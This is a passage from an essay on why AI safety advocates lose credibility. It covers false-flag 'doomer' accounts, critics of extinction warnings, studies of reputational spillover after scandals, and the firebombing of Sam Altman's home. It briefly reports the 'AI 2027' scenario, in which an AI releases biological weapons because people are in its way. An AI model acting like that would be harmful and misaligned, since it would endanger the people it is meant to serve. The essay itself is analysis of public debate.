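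Opponents may also have posed as a doomer online. An X account called "John Doomer" claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. A second account, "Doomers are dumb", argued the other side. According to Obsolete, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project linked both accounts to Build American AI.

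How close that connection was remains unclear. In the title of *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the Tech Oversight Project accuses the super PAC of funding the posts, but in the text it says only that the accounts were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. The group campaigns against big technology companies, so it has no reason to play the story down. It also reports that the super PAC's own affiliates did almost all of the amplification, in which case the posts may not have reached many undecided people.

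If the account was a fake, no advocate could have prevented its posts by being more careful, which is good evidence that opponents can damage a group's name without any help from its members. But a fake doomer is convincing only if the audience already believes that such people exist, and real advocates have said alarming things. In 2024, for example, The New Atlantis introduced effective altruism's troubles with Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for governments to enforce limits on AI with airstrikes on rogue data centres.

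Officials' opinions of AI safety have also changed for reasons unrelated to either side's behaviour. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration was reconsidering because of a powerful new AI model. Four months later it was calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Advocates' warnings had become useful to officials when the frightening model appeared, but the serious prospect of regulation then made them inconvenient.

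### Critics with nothing to sell

Some of the harshest critics of AI warnings dislike AI companies at least as much as they dislike the people who give the warnings, so industry money can't explain all of the criticism.

Pinker accepts AI safety as a subject but rejects AI doom, and he was already sceptical of such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Under the heading "Really? Really?", he opens his essay with the ending of "AI 2027", in which an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then releases a dozen biological weapons because people are in its way. On this view, extinction warnings have a bad name because they sound like fiction, and forecasters make them less believable by adding vivid detail.

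That is partly fair. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told, even if it makes the story easier to picture. A forecaster can reply that a scenario illustrates one way things might go, and that disproving its details does not disprove the general danger. That is logically correct, but a reader who finds the biological weapons absurd may stop paying attention before hearing it.

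Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects instead to the way the industry has framed the question, and thinks that arguing about probabilities misses the point. He points out that Coxon, a junior researcher, repeated warnings that others had made for years, and that hardly any journalist asked where those ideas came from. Interviewers assumed that people who build AI must know best. Ball thinks technology companies taught them to assume this by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The myth makes it seem natural that AI should be specially dangerous, and that only its makers can judge the danger.

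Lennard writes that, whatever executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She says such talk is hardly new in Silicon Valley, but she finds it suspicious that executives returned to it just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

The executives spoke within days of Coxon's posts, which could also explain the timing. It is also unclear whether one worry displaces the other. Nurses and climate activists joined the October walkout to freeze AI, which some organisers had advertised with Hubinger's sentence about extinction. But politicians have limited time, and a bill about rogue superintelligence could easily crowd out one about data centres. In that case, Lennard's complaint would be fair even if every extinction warning were sincere.

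Other critics think the warnings are sincere but orchestrated. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was a long-time believer in AI doom who joined the industry and then chose when to speak, with help from an experienced network. The media company Pirate Wires went further in a post citing unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

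That evidence is thin. If the claim were true, it would damage Coxon's credibility on that point, but a publicist can't make 100 million people read a post overnight. Obsolete observes that if astroturfing could do that, the AI industry would have a better image. Coxon had also feared AI for years before he resigned, which if anything makes him less likely to be faking his concern.

Critics also point to the money behind the warnings. Compact reported that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, but effective altruists also fund malaria nets and animal welfare, so this total is a poor measure of spending on AI. Weiss-Blatt, a critic who writes for Techdirt, found a more revealing grant of $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, for work that included "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential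 risk from AI. It makes sense for an organisation that wants to protect a shared reputation to pay for that, but to a critic it looks like proof that the warnings are scripted.

### Whether the warnings are a corporate plot

Alexander replied in October 2026 to people who think AI companies spread extinction warnings for profit. He describes three versions of the theory, in which companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting the public from present harms, or hoping for rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

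His first argument is that experts outside the companies are worried too. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers that he cites, 72% wanted more priority for safety research, and a majority saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. Hinton left Google so he could warn people freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

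Alexander claims that outsiders are "just as concerned" as people at the companies. The survey doesn't establish that, because most respondents were academics and he gives no comparable figure for company staff. But his argument doesn't require the two groups to be equally worried. If thousands of people with no company to promote share a fear, the companies can't have invented it for marketing.

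His second argument is that Amodei held these opinions too early to have adopted them to raise the value of Anthropic, which he founded in 2021. Amodei debated the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he publicly worried about an arms race and hoped that AI organisations would cooperate.

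Finally, Alexander thinks that if the plots were real, they would be incredibly stupid. Lennard herself noted that AI stocks had fallen in September during the latest round of warnings. This gives him some support, since a sales pitch would be expected to raise them.

This disposes of the claim that the fear is a corporate invention. It does much less to answer Ball and Lennard. A survey of AI researchers doesn't meet Ball's objection that the public defers too readily to AI researchers, who may understand language models very well and have no special knowledge of how civilisations end. Lennard has already said that the executives' sincerity is beside the point. (Ball's own history does weaken his subtitle, which calls extinction by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". He dates prominent warnings to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Stephen Hawking, neither of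 whom was selling AI.)

The evidence that clears Amodei of one charge also supports another. If he was discussing strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, then company leaders and their critics do come from the same small circle. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams treats this closeness as a reason to distrust effective altruists and wants people outside the circle to lead the opposition to AI companies. A reader can believe that all these people are sincere and still doubt that they will act against their friends and former colleagues.

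Company leaders therefore affect how people receive everyone else's warnings about AI. Coxon felt he had to add that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", although he was leaving the company and probably giving up millions of dollars. He was answering a suspicion that executives had created by warning about products they continued to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which added to the suspicion.

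Independent campaigners face the same suspicion. A week after Coxon resigned, Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) told people to distrust the "self-interested billionaires" but believe them about the danger. The digital rights group had campaigned against AI surveillance for years and clearly didn't want the public to confuse its position with Altman's.

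Executives can also make independent advocates more credible. Senator Bernie Sanders defended his planned ban on superintelligence by saying that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. A volunteer from PauseAI can't offer that kind of insider confirmation. But volunteers can't control what executives do, and volunteers may lose credibility when an executive says that AI could end the world and then launches a new model.

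### Whether advocates have cried wolf

The charge of crying wolf has two versions. One is that people predict doom whenever a new technology appears. The other is that AI safety advocates have repeatedly and wrongly called particular models catastrophic.

There is little historical support for the first version. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, but they didn't expect railways to end the human race. People in 1880s New York had good reason to fear electricity, because overhead wires had killed people. A man in Hawaii did sue in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. Many of the people who study AI, by contrast, share the fear. That doesn't prove them right, but it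 makes an amateur's mistake about a particle accelerator a poor guide to whether they are wrong.

The millennium bug is a more discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that a successful warning will restore a group's credibility. Programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and they spent years fixing the problem. Very little broke, so many people remember the episode as a panic.

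The claim that the bad name comes from the advocates' own record depends on finding predictions that failed. One AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that met the advocate's standard. The search was far from thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, the advocate's followers mostly agreed with the warnings, and the standard was high. But critics who accuse the field of false alarms also tend not to name any failed predictions. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said in the same year that AI smarter than people could arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure until 2043.

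The search found some embarrassing cases. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, classed models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations as a potential existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and no catastrophe had followed. The Future Society had recommended a precaution and made no prediction, but most listeners won't keep that distinction in mind. If a group asks for emergency powers over a program that turns out to be harmless, people will reasonably remember a false alarm.

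Advocates who avoid giving dates are still open to criticism. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to predict when catastrophe will come. Nobody can prove him wrong in any particular year, but critics can say his claim is untestable. A correct warning also does less for an advocate's reputation if it was hard to disprove.

Recent warnings are easier to check but also easier to misremember. Pinker points out that the "AI 2027" forecasters called 2027 their "modal (most likely) year", and that it was only weeks away when he wrote. In the scenario, the decisive advances in AI come in 2027 and the deaths in 2030. A modal year is also a weaker prediction than it sounds. A forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year while giving it only a 15% chance, as long as every other year gets less. The forecasters' median dates were later, but few headlines will explain the difference between a mode and a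 median if 2027 passes quietly.

Coxon's warning could suffer in the same way. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger partly confirmed this claim about their beliefs straight away, although his own estimate covered ten years, not four. By 2031, people may remember only that a man from Anthropic said everyone would be dead by then.

So far, the public doesn't seem to have stopped listening. The 63% in *Politico*'s poll came after years in which companies released one model after another without disaster. Earlier research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. The two results are compatible, because people can think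 a danger is real and still worry more about other things. Neither suggests that past warnings have made the public stop believing advocates, though the Hugging Face attack may have restored some trust that advocates had lost.

### When restraint would pay

Pinker separates safety researchers from doomers, but Faine Greenwood does not in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026). The essay imagines a country that ignores aviation engineers and pays "Drone Safety Researchers" to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) also treats AI safety as one movement with one motive, the fear of superintelligence, and blames the movement for making AI more secretive and more concentrated in a few companies.

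Greenwood's satire favours ordinary, boring regulation by experienced officials, so opposition to regulation isn't what leads people to lump researchers together with doomers. A careful researcher can hope to keep Pinker's respect by staying careful, but Greenwood counts even that researcher as a member of the dog-thumb profession from the start.

The value of restraint depends on how audiences form their opinion of the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are twenty advocates. Eighteen are fairly careful, each with a 5% chance of saying something outrageous in a given year, and two are reckless, each with a 90% chance.

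| | Outrageous statements expected per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 2.7 | 99.6% |
| The eighteen become perfectly careful | 1.8 | 99% |
| The two reckless advocates become as careful as the rest | 1.0 | 64% |

Suppose two of twenty advocates are reckless and the other eighteen tone down what they say. If audiences judge the group by its whole record, the eighteen can cut the damage by a third. If opponents need only one outrageous statement a year and can show it to everybody, the eighteen achieve almost nothing, because audiences still see that statement, and they lose whatever bluntness would have gained them. Calming the two reckless advocates would help a great deal in either case, but they are the least likely to listen.

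Even that may overstate what restraint can do, because opponents who can't find anything outrageous will use something milder, as they did when they criticised METR for its chief executive's opinions on immigration. Still, advocates gain something by leaving opponents only weak material, since an unpopular opinion on immigration probably does less harm than a call to burn down a laboratory. They may lose that advantage too if opponents are willing to fabricate something outrageous.

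Most audiences probably fall somewhere in between. An official who has worked with METR for a year can judge it by its record, so a hostile post on X may not change her mind. Someone who has seen only the post has nothing to weigh against it. Careful conduct could therefore protect METR's reputation among officials who work with it but do nothing for it online.

Advocates also can't judge their own conduct by how often they are attacked. The attacks Johnston counted rose when a warning succeeded and lawmakers began to talk about regulation. A group too timid to threaten anyone's business might go years without bad press and conclude that its restraint had earned it a good reputation.

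## Whether people judge a whole group by one member

The fishery comparison and the main argument for restraint both hold only if one advocate's conduct changes what people think of the others. Researchers have measured this kind of spillover after scandals in industry, science and charity. They usually find some, but the harm to innocent parties ranges from none to more than half of what guilty parties suffer.

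### Cars and milk

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied the effect on other German carmakers. One of their methods, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group's sales with the change in a similar group's over the same period, so that anything affecting both groups equally, such as a rise in fuel prices, cancels out. They found that the scandal cut the other German firms' annual sales by 34.6%, and that buyers valued these firms' cars at $2,057 less on average.

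These firms could also have gained from the scandal, since someone who gave up on buying a Volkswagen might have chosen a BMW instead. The measured loss is what remained after any such gains. But some of Volkswagen's customers presumably went to Japanese or American firms, which would make the German firms look worse by comparison even if nobody trusted them less. Comparing sales was therefore not enough, so Bachmann and colleagues also estimated how buyers choose between cars, which helps to separate lost trust from ordinary switching.

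The two figures also show that a small loss of trust can have large effects. On a $45,000 car, $2,057 is less than 5% of the price, yet sales fell by more than a third because buyers had plenty of similar cars to choose from. A journalist with several experts to call, or a legislator with several causes to take up, may switch just as quickly.

Foreign buyers reacted even more strongly in 2008, when inspectors found the industrial chemical melamine in Chinese milk products. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined official inspection reports with records of each firm's exports. The contaminated firms' export revenue dropped 84% relative to the national trend. The effect on firms with clean products was 64% as large.

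The spillover was smaller in countries where people had better information about who was involved, and it hurt new firms more than established ones. Both results support the idea that the innocent suffer less when people can trace wrongdoing to those responsible.

Another result was that firms cleared by government inspectors did no better than firms that nobody had inspected. Buyers may not have heard about the inspections, or the scandal may have made them distrust the inspectors too. An AI safety group could have the same problem if it asked another AI safety group to vouch for it.

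Some of the buyers' suspicion may have been reasonable. Bai and colleagues found that supply chain structure mattered, especially where dairies and their suppliers were separate firms with fragmented relationships. A foreign buyer could hardly know whether a clean dairy would get its next delivery from a contaminated source. Similarly, many people who warn about AI cite the same few surveys and forecasts. If one of those proved badly wrong, an official would have good reason to doubt everyone who had relied on it.

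### Fraud in science

Scientists ought to be better than shoppers at judging who is at fault, since they know the field and can read the notice explaining why a journal retracted a paper. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Retractions*, using more than 1,100 retracted biomedical papers. They used a subject-matching algorithm to find about 60,000 related papers, each published before the relevant retraction. They then compared citations to these papers with citations to 110,000 others from the same journals and years.

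| Papers | Change in citations after the retraction |
|---|---|
| The retracted papers themselves | −69% |
| All related papers | −6% |
| Related papers, after deliberate deception | −7.8% |
| Related papers, after an honest mistake | No decline |
| Related papers in fields that had recently been growing fast | −14.4% |
| Related papers in other fields | −3.4% |
| Related papers that had cited the retracted one | −14.8% |
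| Older related papers that the retracted one had cited | +6.1% |

The figures from the third row down cover 589 retractions in which fraud or error had invalidated the paper's results. The loss to related papers kept growing in later years.

A forecaster whose sincere prediction about AI turns out to be wrong has made an honest mistake, not deceived anyone. If audiences reacted as these biologists did, the mistake would do little harm to other forecasters. But biologists can look up why a journal retracted a paper, while a newspaper reader who vaguely remembers that "the doomers got it wrong" probably doesn't know whether they were careless, dishonest or unlucky.

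The last row of the table shows a case where rivals gained. Scientists who stayed in the field seem to have gone back to older, sound work that the retracted paper had built on. Similarly, an official who stops trusting one AI forecaster could turn to a more careful one, if she is still interested in the subject. But many scientists left, and Azoulay and colleagues found that fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields and that funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell even more sharply.

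Scientists may have left because they learned that the field was less promising than they had thought, or because they feared that working in it would damage their own reputations. The second explanation fits the finding that fraud did more harm than honest error even when both left a paper's results worthless. It also fits the finding that industry researchers, who probably care less about academic status, reacted much less than academics. But in an earlier version of *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) conceded that they couldn't rule out the first explanation.

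Hussinger and Pellens's *Guilt by association* studied former collaborators of scientists whom the US Office of Research Integrity found guilty of misconduct in cases from 1993 to 2008. These collaborators had no part in the misconduct, but other scientists afterwards cited them 8–9% less than a comparison group. The guilty scientists' own citations fell by 39% in a similar estimate, so the collaborators' loss was about a fifth as large.

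The Office names the guilty and describes what they did, so it was about as easy as it could be to tell who was responsible, but some of the blame still spread to others. Hussinger and Pellens cite an older example from Hollywood during the anti-communist Red Scare, when actors who had merely been associated with someone on the blacklist were significantly less likely to get film roles.

The collaborators kept publishing at the same rate, which suggests that other scientists' attitudes had changed, not the collaborators' effort. The fall in citations remained after Hussinger and Pellens subtracted the largest number that could have come from the guilty scientists, who may have left research and stopped citing their old colleagues. When they instead counted citations over a moving three-year window, most of their models showed little effect, although the one that best controlled for differences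 between scientists still showed a drop of 9%.

The least-cited quarter of collaborators lost 34% of their citations, the next quarter 20% and the next 11%, while the most-cited quarter had no statistically significant loss. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a similar finding by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi about the co-authors of retracted papers. The most eminent 10% saw hardly any effect on their other work, while everyone else suffered a significant penalty.

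If audiences treat AI advocates in the same way, Geoffrey Hinton could keep his credibility after another advocate's scandal while a junior policy researcher lost much of hers. The most influential advocates would then have less reason to protect the group's reputation, because they would have the least to lose if it suffered.

### Charities and shared labels

Charities are more like AI advocates than carmakers are. Few donors visit the homeless shelter they support, so they have to take much on trust, as most people do with forecasts about AI.

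*Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Hsu and Myung, 2022) reports six studies of how people respond after seeing someone betray another person's trust. Some were economic games, and others involved real donations or judgments of how likely a charity was to have a future scandal. People who had seen a betrayal were less willing to trust a newcomer, but only if the newcomer belonged, at least in name, to the same group as the offender. Chou, Hsu and Myung attributed this distrust to people's sense that someone had violated their expectations.

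A shared name was therefore both necessary and sufficient for distrust to spread. This suggests that the dispute over the word "doomer" concerns reputation as well as manners. A reader who learns that "an AI doomer" did something outrageous may think less of the next person a newspaper describes that way. If the newspaper names only the individual, the reader has less reason to connect the two.

People can also link one person to another on their own. Roberts, Levine and Risen ran 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people, about half of them online games in which pairs exchanged money. According to Texas McCombs' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, people carried a bad experience with one person over to the next. For example, a customer who gets wrong information from one service representative is less inclined to trust the next.

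Outside the laboratory, *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities* (Grant and Potoski, 2013) studied the ratings site Charity Navigator, which gives American charities zero to four stars. Each charity's page also shows the ratings of nearby charities that do similar work. When the average rating of these peers rose or fell by one star, donations to the charity rose or fell by about 3.6%.

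Grant and Potoski also used tax records to calculate the star ratings that unrated charities would have received. Among these charities, their peers' ratings made no difference to donations. The site seemed to have created a shared reputation by showing people which charities belonged together.

*Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Nonprofits* (Grant and Potoski, 2015) attributes the link between a charity's donations and its peers' ratings to the charities, which apparently changed their fundraising in response to the ratings, and not to a reaction by donors. Similarly, if AI groups cancelled events and stopped giving interviews after an outrage, they could get less support even if nobody thought any worse of them.

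Rivals may also benefit from each other's failures. In a thesis using Charity Navigator's data, Pela (2024) found that a charity received less in donations when its competitors' ratings were higher, which is consistent with donors using the ratings to choose between similar charities. Pela treats the result cautiously, but a donor who rejects one organisation still has money to give and may give it to another.

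In February 2018, newspapers reported that staff of the British charity Oxfam had paid for sex in Haiti. Charity Times' *Over half of donors feel ‘negatively’ about the charity sector post-Oxfam scandal* reported a survey of more than 1,000 people. About 67% said the scandal had made them think worse of Oxfam, and more than 60% said they now had negative views of charities in general. Taken at face value, these figures mean the scandal hurt the reputation of charities in general almost as much as Oxfam's.

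Surveys from before and after the scandal show a much smaller change. Sight Magazine reported that the research consultancy nfpSynergy found 60% of people confident in charities the previous November and 54% after the scandal. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 2 to 10 points because of sampling error. The scandal mostly hurt overseas aid agencies, which people already trusted less, and left other kinds of charity unharmed.

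People asked about a scandal naturally say that it bothered them, and some of those who reported negative views of charities had probably held them for years. In a Charity Commission survey that Sight Magazine also reported, nearly half of Britons said their trust in charities had fallen, but a third had said so in 2016, well before the Oxfam story broke. A poll that asks whether an outrage has lowered people's opinion of AI safety groups will exaggerate the outrage's effect in the same way, unless pollsters also asked about those groups beforehand.

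Similarity mattered in North America too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor anger at sexual harassment hurts charities even where abuse didn't happen* describes a survey of more than 3,100 people in the United States and Canada. Of the donors who had cut their giving to a charity after hearing of a harassment allegation, nearly 39% had also withheld a planned gift from another charity with a similar mission and a better reputation, though most had not.

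### How a small spillover can do a lot of harm

A simple model helps explain why the spillover was 64% of the direct effect for milk and about a tenth for retractions. Suppose an official thinks each AI advocate is reliable with probability π. She also thinks there is a probability s that the advocates are either all reliable or all unreliable. Otherwise, each advocate's reliability is independent of the others'.

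She then learns for certain that one advocate is unreliable. A second advocate can be reliable only if they aren't all alike, which has probability 1 − s, and if the second one happens to be reliable, which has probability π. Her trust in the second advocate therefore becomes

(1 − s)π

An observer loses all her trust in the guilty advocate and a fraction s of her trust in every other advocate, where s is the probability she gives to all advocates being alike.

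If π is 50% and s is 10%, her trust in each innocent advocate falls from 50% to 45%. In a group of twenty, the guilty advocate loses 50 points of trust and the other nineteen lose 95 between them. So even if the spillover onto each bystander is only a tenth of the direct effect, as it was for retractions, bystanders can suffer most of the total harm. In the retraction data, each related paper lost only about one citation every six years, but a typical field lost 75 citations in total over the period that Azoulay and colleagues observed.

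A personal record gives an advocate some protection. If s is 50%, the news about the guilty advocate lowers the official's confidence in an advocate she knows nothing about from 50% to 25%. If another advocate's record had already made her 95% confident in that person, the same news lowers her confidence only to 86%. Similarly, among scientists, the least-known collaborators suffered most.

The model leaves out that the official still needs advice. If she has to write a law about AI and stops taking one adviser's calls, she may spend more time with another. That second adviser would then gain influence, even though the official trusts all her advisers slightly less.

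### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, setting an outer gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Soon afterwards, police arrested the suspect, a man from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. According to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about "our impending extinction", in which he allegedly wrote of encouraging others to kill. Federal prosecutors charged him with firearms and explosives offences, and he faced state charges including attempted murder.

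His known links to campaign groups were slight. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and had no involvement beyond his 34 messages there. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator judged it ambiguous and warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that after the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, but stopped after realising that investigators might need them.

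He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said that someone answered with a firm yes several months before the attack, and that he stopped posting after that.

All the groups condemned the violence. PauseAI wished "safety and peace" to Altman and his family. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. His institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), so it had a reputational reason to condemn the violence as well as a moral one. Stop AI said that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence and that in 2025 it had removed both of its founders, one of whom had allegedly made the threats that led to OpenAI's lockdown that November.

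The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that people quickly looked for someone to blame. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite. Others replied that AI executives had often warned of disaster themselves. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, criticised incendiary rhetoric about AI without naming any group. Altman at first linked the attack to a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*, which he called "incendiary", but later withdrew the word.

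Agustín Covarrubias, a co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. He also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing radicalisation had to be a continuing effort.

Weiss-Blatt went further, arguing that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise young and anxious people even if they contain no call for violence. She singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2024 documentary in which John Sherman interviews PauseAI US's founder, Holly Elmore, but acknowledged that Elmore has never advocated violence.

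This charge goes further than guilt by association. If extinction warnings helped motivate the suspect, the people who gave them played some part in what he did, and an observer who thinks less of them is judging them for their own conduct. The document he was carrying makes it plausible that such warnings influenced him, but it doesn't show which ones, and Altman has also warned of extinction. Krishnan blamed "doomers", which singled out campaigners and left out executives like Altman.

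The Decoder's coverage shows how an early report can link a person to a group. Its first article said the attacker was unknown. Two days later, the headline of an update called him a likely "Pause AI follower", and a second update that day reported the group's statement that he had never been one of its activists. Readers who saw only the earlier update would have missed the correction.

### The public, officials and opponents

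Many members of the public have never heard of the groups that warn about AI. Akshyae Singh, who trains video makers to explain AI safety, told Transformer that most people's response to the field is "Who are you guys?" This obscurity can make things worse, even though the fishery comparison may seem irrelevant to people who have no opinion of the group to lower. Someone who first meets PauseAI in a story about a firebombing learns at the same time that the group exists and that it has a connection with violence, much as Charity Navigator's visitors learned which charities to think of together.

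Some people online approved of the attack. Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about it and offering to contribute to the suspect's bail, and compared them with admirers of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. These commenters are not a representative sample, but their jokes suggest that some people saw an attack on a billionaire and gave little thought to AI safety groups. If so, the attack could not have helped or harmed those groups' reputations among them.

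Elmore expects people to confuse campaigners with attackers less often as they learn more about AI. The milk study supports her prediction, since spillover was smaller where buyers were better informed. The Volkswagen study gives reason to doubt it, because American drivers could surely tell a BMW from a Volkswagen, yet BMW still seems to have suffered for being German.

Journalists are better informed, but their headlines may not reflect what they know. Goldman's article distinguishes PauseAI from Stop AI and quotes Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, on how easy it is to conflate groups that raise concerns about AI. Its headline calls both "the anti-AI groups facing questions". *Fortune*'s headline on Lozano and Oyekanmi's report calls the suspect an "AI doomer", a term that doesn't appear in the report itself. People who see only the headlines mainly get the label and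 miss the facts they would need to judge each group separately, which are in the full articles.

The label also determines who shares the blame. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home and left a note that read "No data centers". The councillor had supported a data centre. A reader who thinks of "anti-AI groups" may connect the two attacks and also blame local residents worried about their electricity bills, while one who thinks of "doomers" will blame Yudkowsky but not the residents.

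Officials hold different views of the same people. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as only a step to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that an incident could lower one office's opinion of AI safety groups while only confirming the low opinion another already had.

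The clearest harm to PauseAI US was lost time. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, reporters were asking her about a man she had never worked with. But Congress didn't lose interest in AI risk. Five months later, three senators were drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risks. They might have moved faster without the attack, but it clearly didn't make it impossible to discuss warnings of extinction.

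Spillover has to be tested differently among declared opponents. Their opinion of AI campaigners had little room to fall, so their anger after the attack is almost no evidence either way. Their influence comes from what they tell others. If Chou and colleagues are right that distrust follows a shared name, Krishnan could spread it by using the word "doomers", and opponents had many more chances to do so when they attacked AI safety groups in autumn 2026. Krishnan was also a White House adviser, so people read his post as the view of an official as well as a critic.

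### An experiment on AI advocates

Milk, medical papers and charities are only partly comparable to warnings about AI. An experiment could measure the spillover directly by showing people a statement from one person who warns about AI risk and then asking how much they trust another.

Researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups, each of which would read a different version of a short news story about the same advocate. In the first version the advocate gives a routine talk, in the second a forecast they made for a specific date has failed, and in the third they have called for people to burn down AI laboratories. Participants would then read a warning from a second advocate at a different organisation and rate how much they trust that person on a scale from 0 to 100. The spillover is the difference in this rating between the groups.

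The researchers could also vary whether the stories call both people "AI doomers" or give only their names and employers. If the label spreads distrust, the spillover should be larger when both people share it. They could also make the second advocate a famous scientist for some participants and an unknown campaigner for others. Everyone would also rate someone unconnected with AI, such as a flood engineer, to check that the story hadn't simply made them more suspicious in general. Ratings of an AI executive would show whether the other side gains trust.

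The experiment would need to be large to detect a small spillover. Suppose the call to burn down laboratories lowers trust in the advocate who made it by 30 points. A spillover of a tenth, as in the retraction study, would lower trust in the second advocate by 3 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, each group needs about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Social Change Lab's trial of AI messages had 3,467 participants, which would be enough for three groups. A spillover as large as the one for milk would be about 19 points, and detecting it would take fewer than 30 people in each group.

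Testing the label's effect is harder because it means comparing two spillovers, one with the label and one without. To detect a 3-point difference between them, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each of four groups. They could recruit that many members of the public, but not that many legislators. With the few hundred legislative staff and journalists who might agree to take part, they could detect only fairly large effects.

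Even a large experiment would probably exaggerate the spillover at first, because participants would read about both advocates within a few minutes. Outside the experiment, weeks may pass between an outrage and the next warning, and people forget who said what. The researchers could ask about the second advocate again a month later without repeating the first story. If the distrust had disappeared, the group's reputation would recover quickly between incidents. If people still distrusted the second advocate after forgetting the first one's name, one person's conduct would have done lasting damage to the others.

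## Whether extreme voices help or hurt moderate ones

If distrust spreads from one advocate to the next, a blockade or a wild prediction should make careful advocates somewhat less credible. But people also judge by comparison, and someone with a petition may look more reasonable next to someone throwing stones. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term *radical flank effect* for the effect, good or bad, of a movement's radical members on the standing of its moderate ones. Haines notes in *Radical Flank Effects* that outsiders may find a group radical because of its objectives, rhetoric or tactics. Most of the research is about tactics, whereas arguments over AI warnings are often about a factual claim.

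### Donations to civil rights groups

In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, Haines tested the popular belief that militant black activists had damaged the American civil rights movement. He examined the outside income of seven organisations, from the National Urban League at the moderate end to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) at the radical end. If the militants had discredited the whole movement, donors should have given the moderates less.

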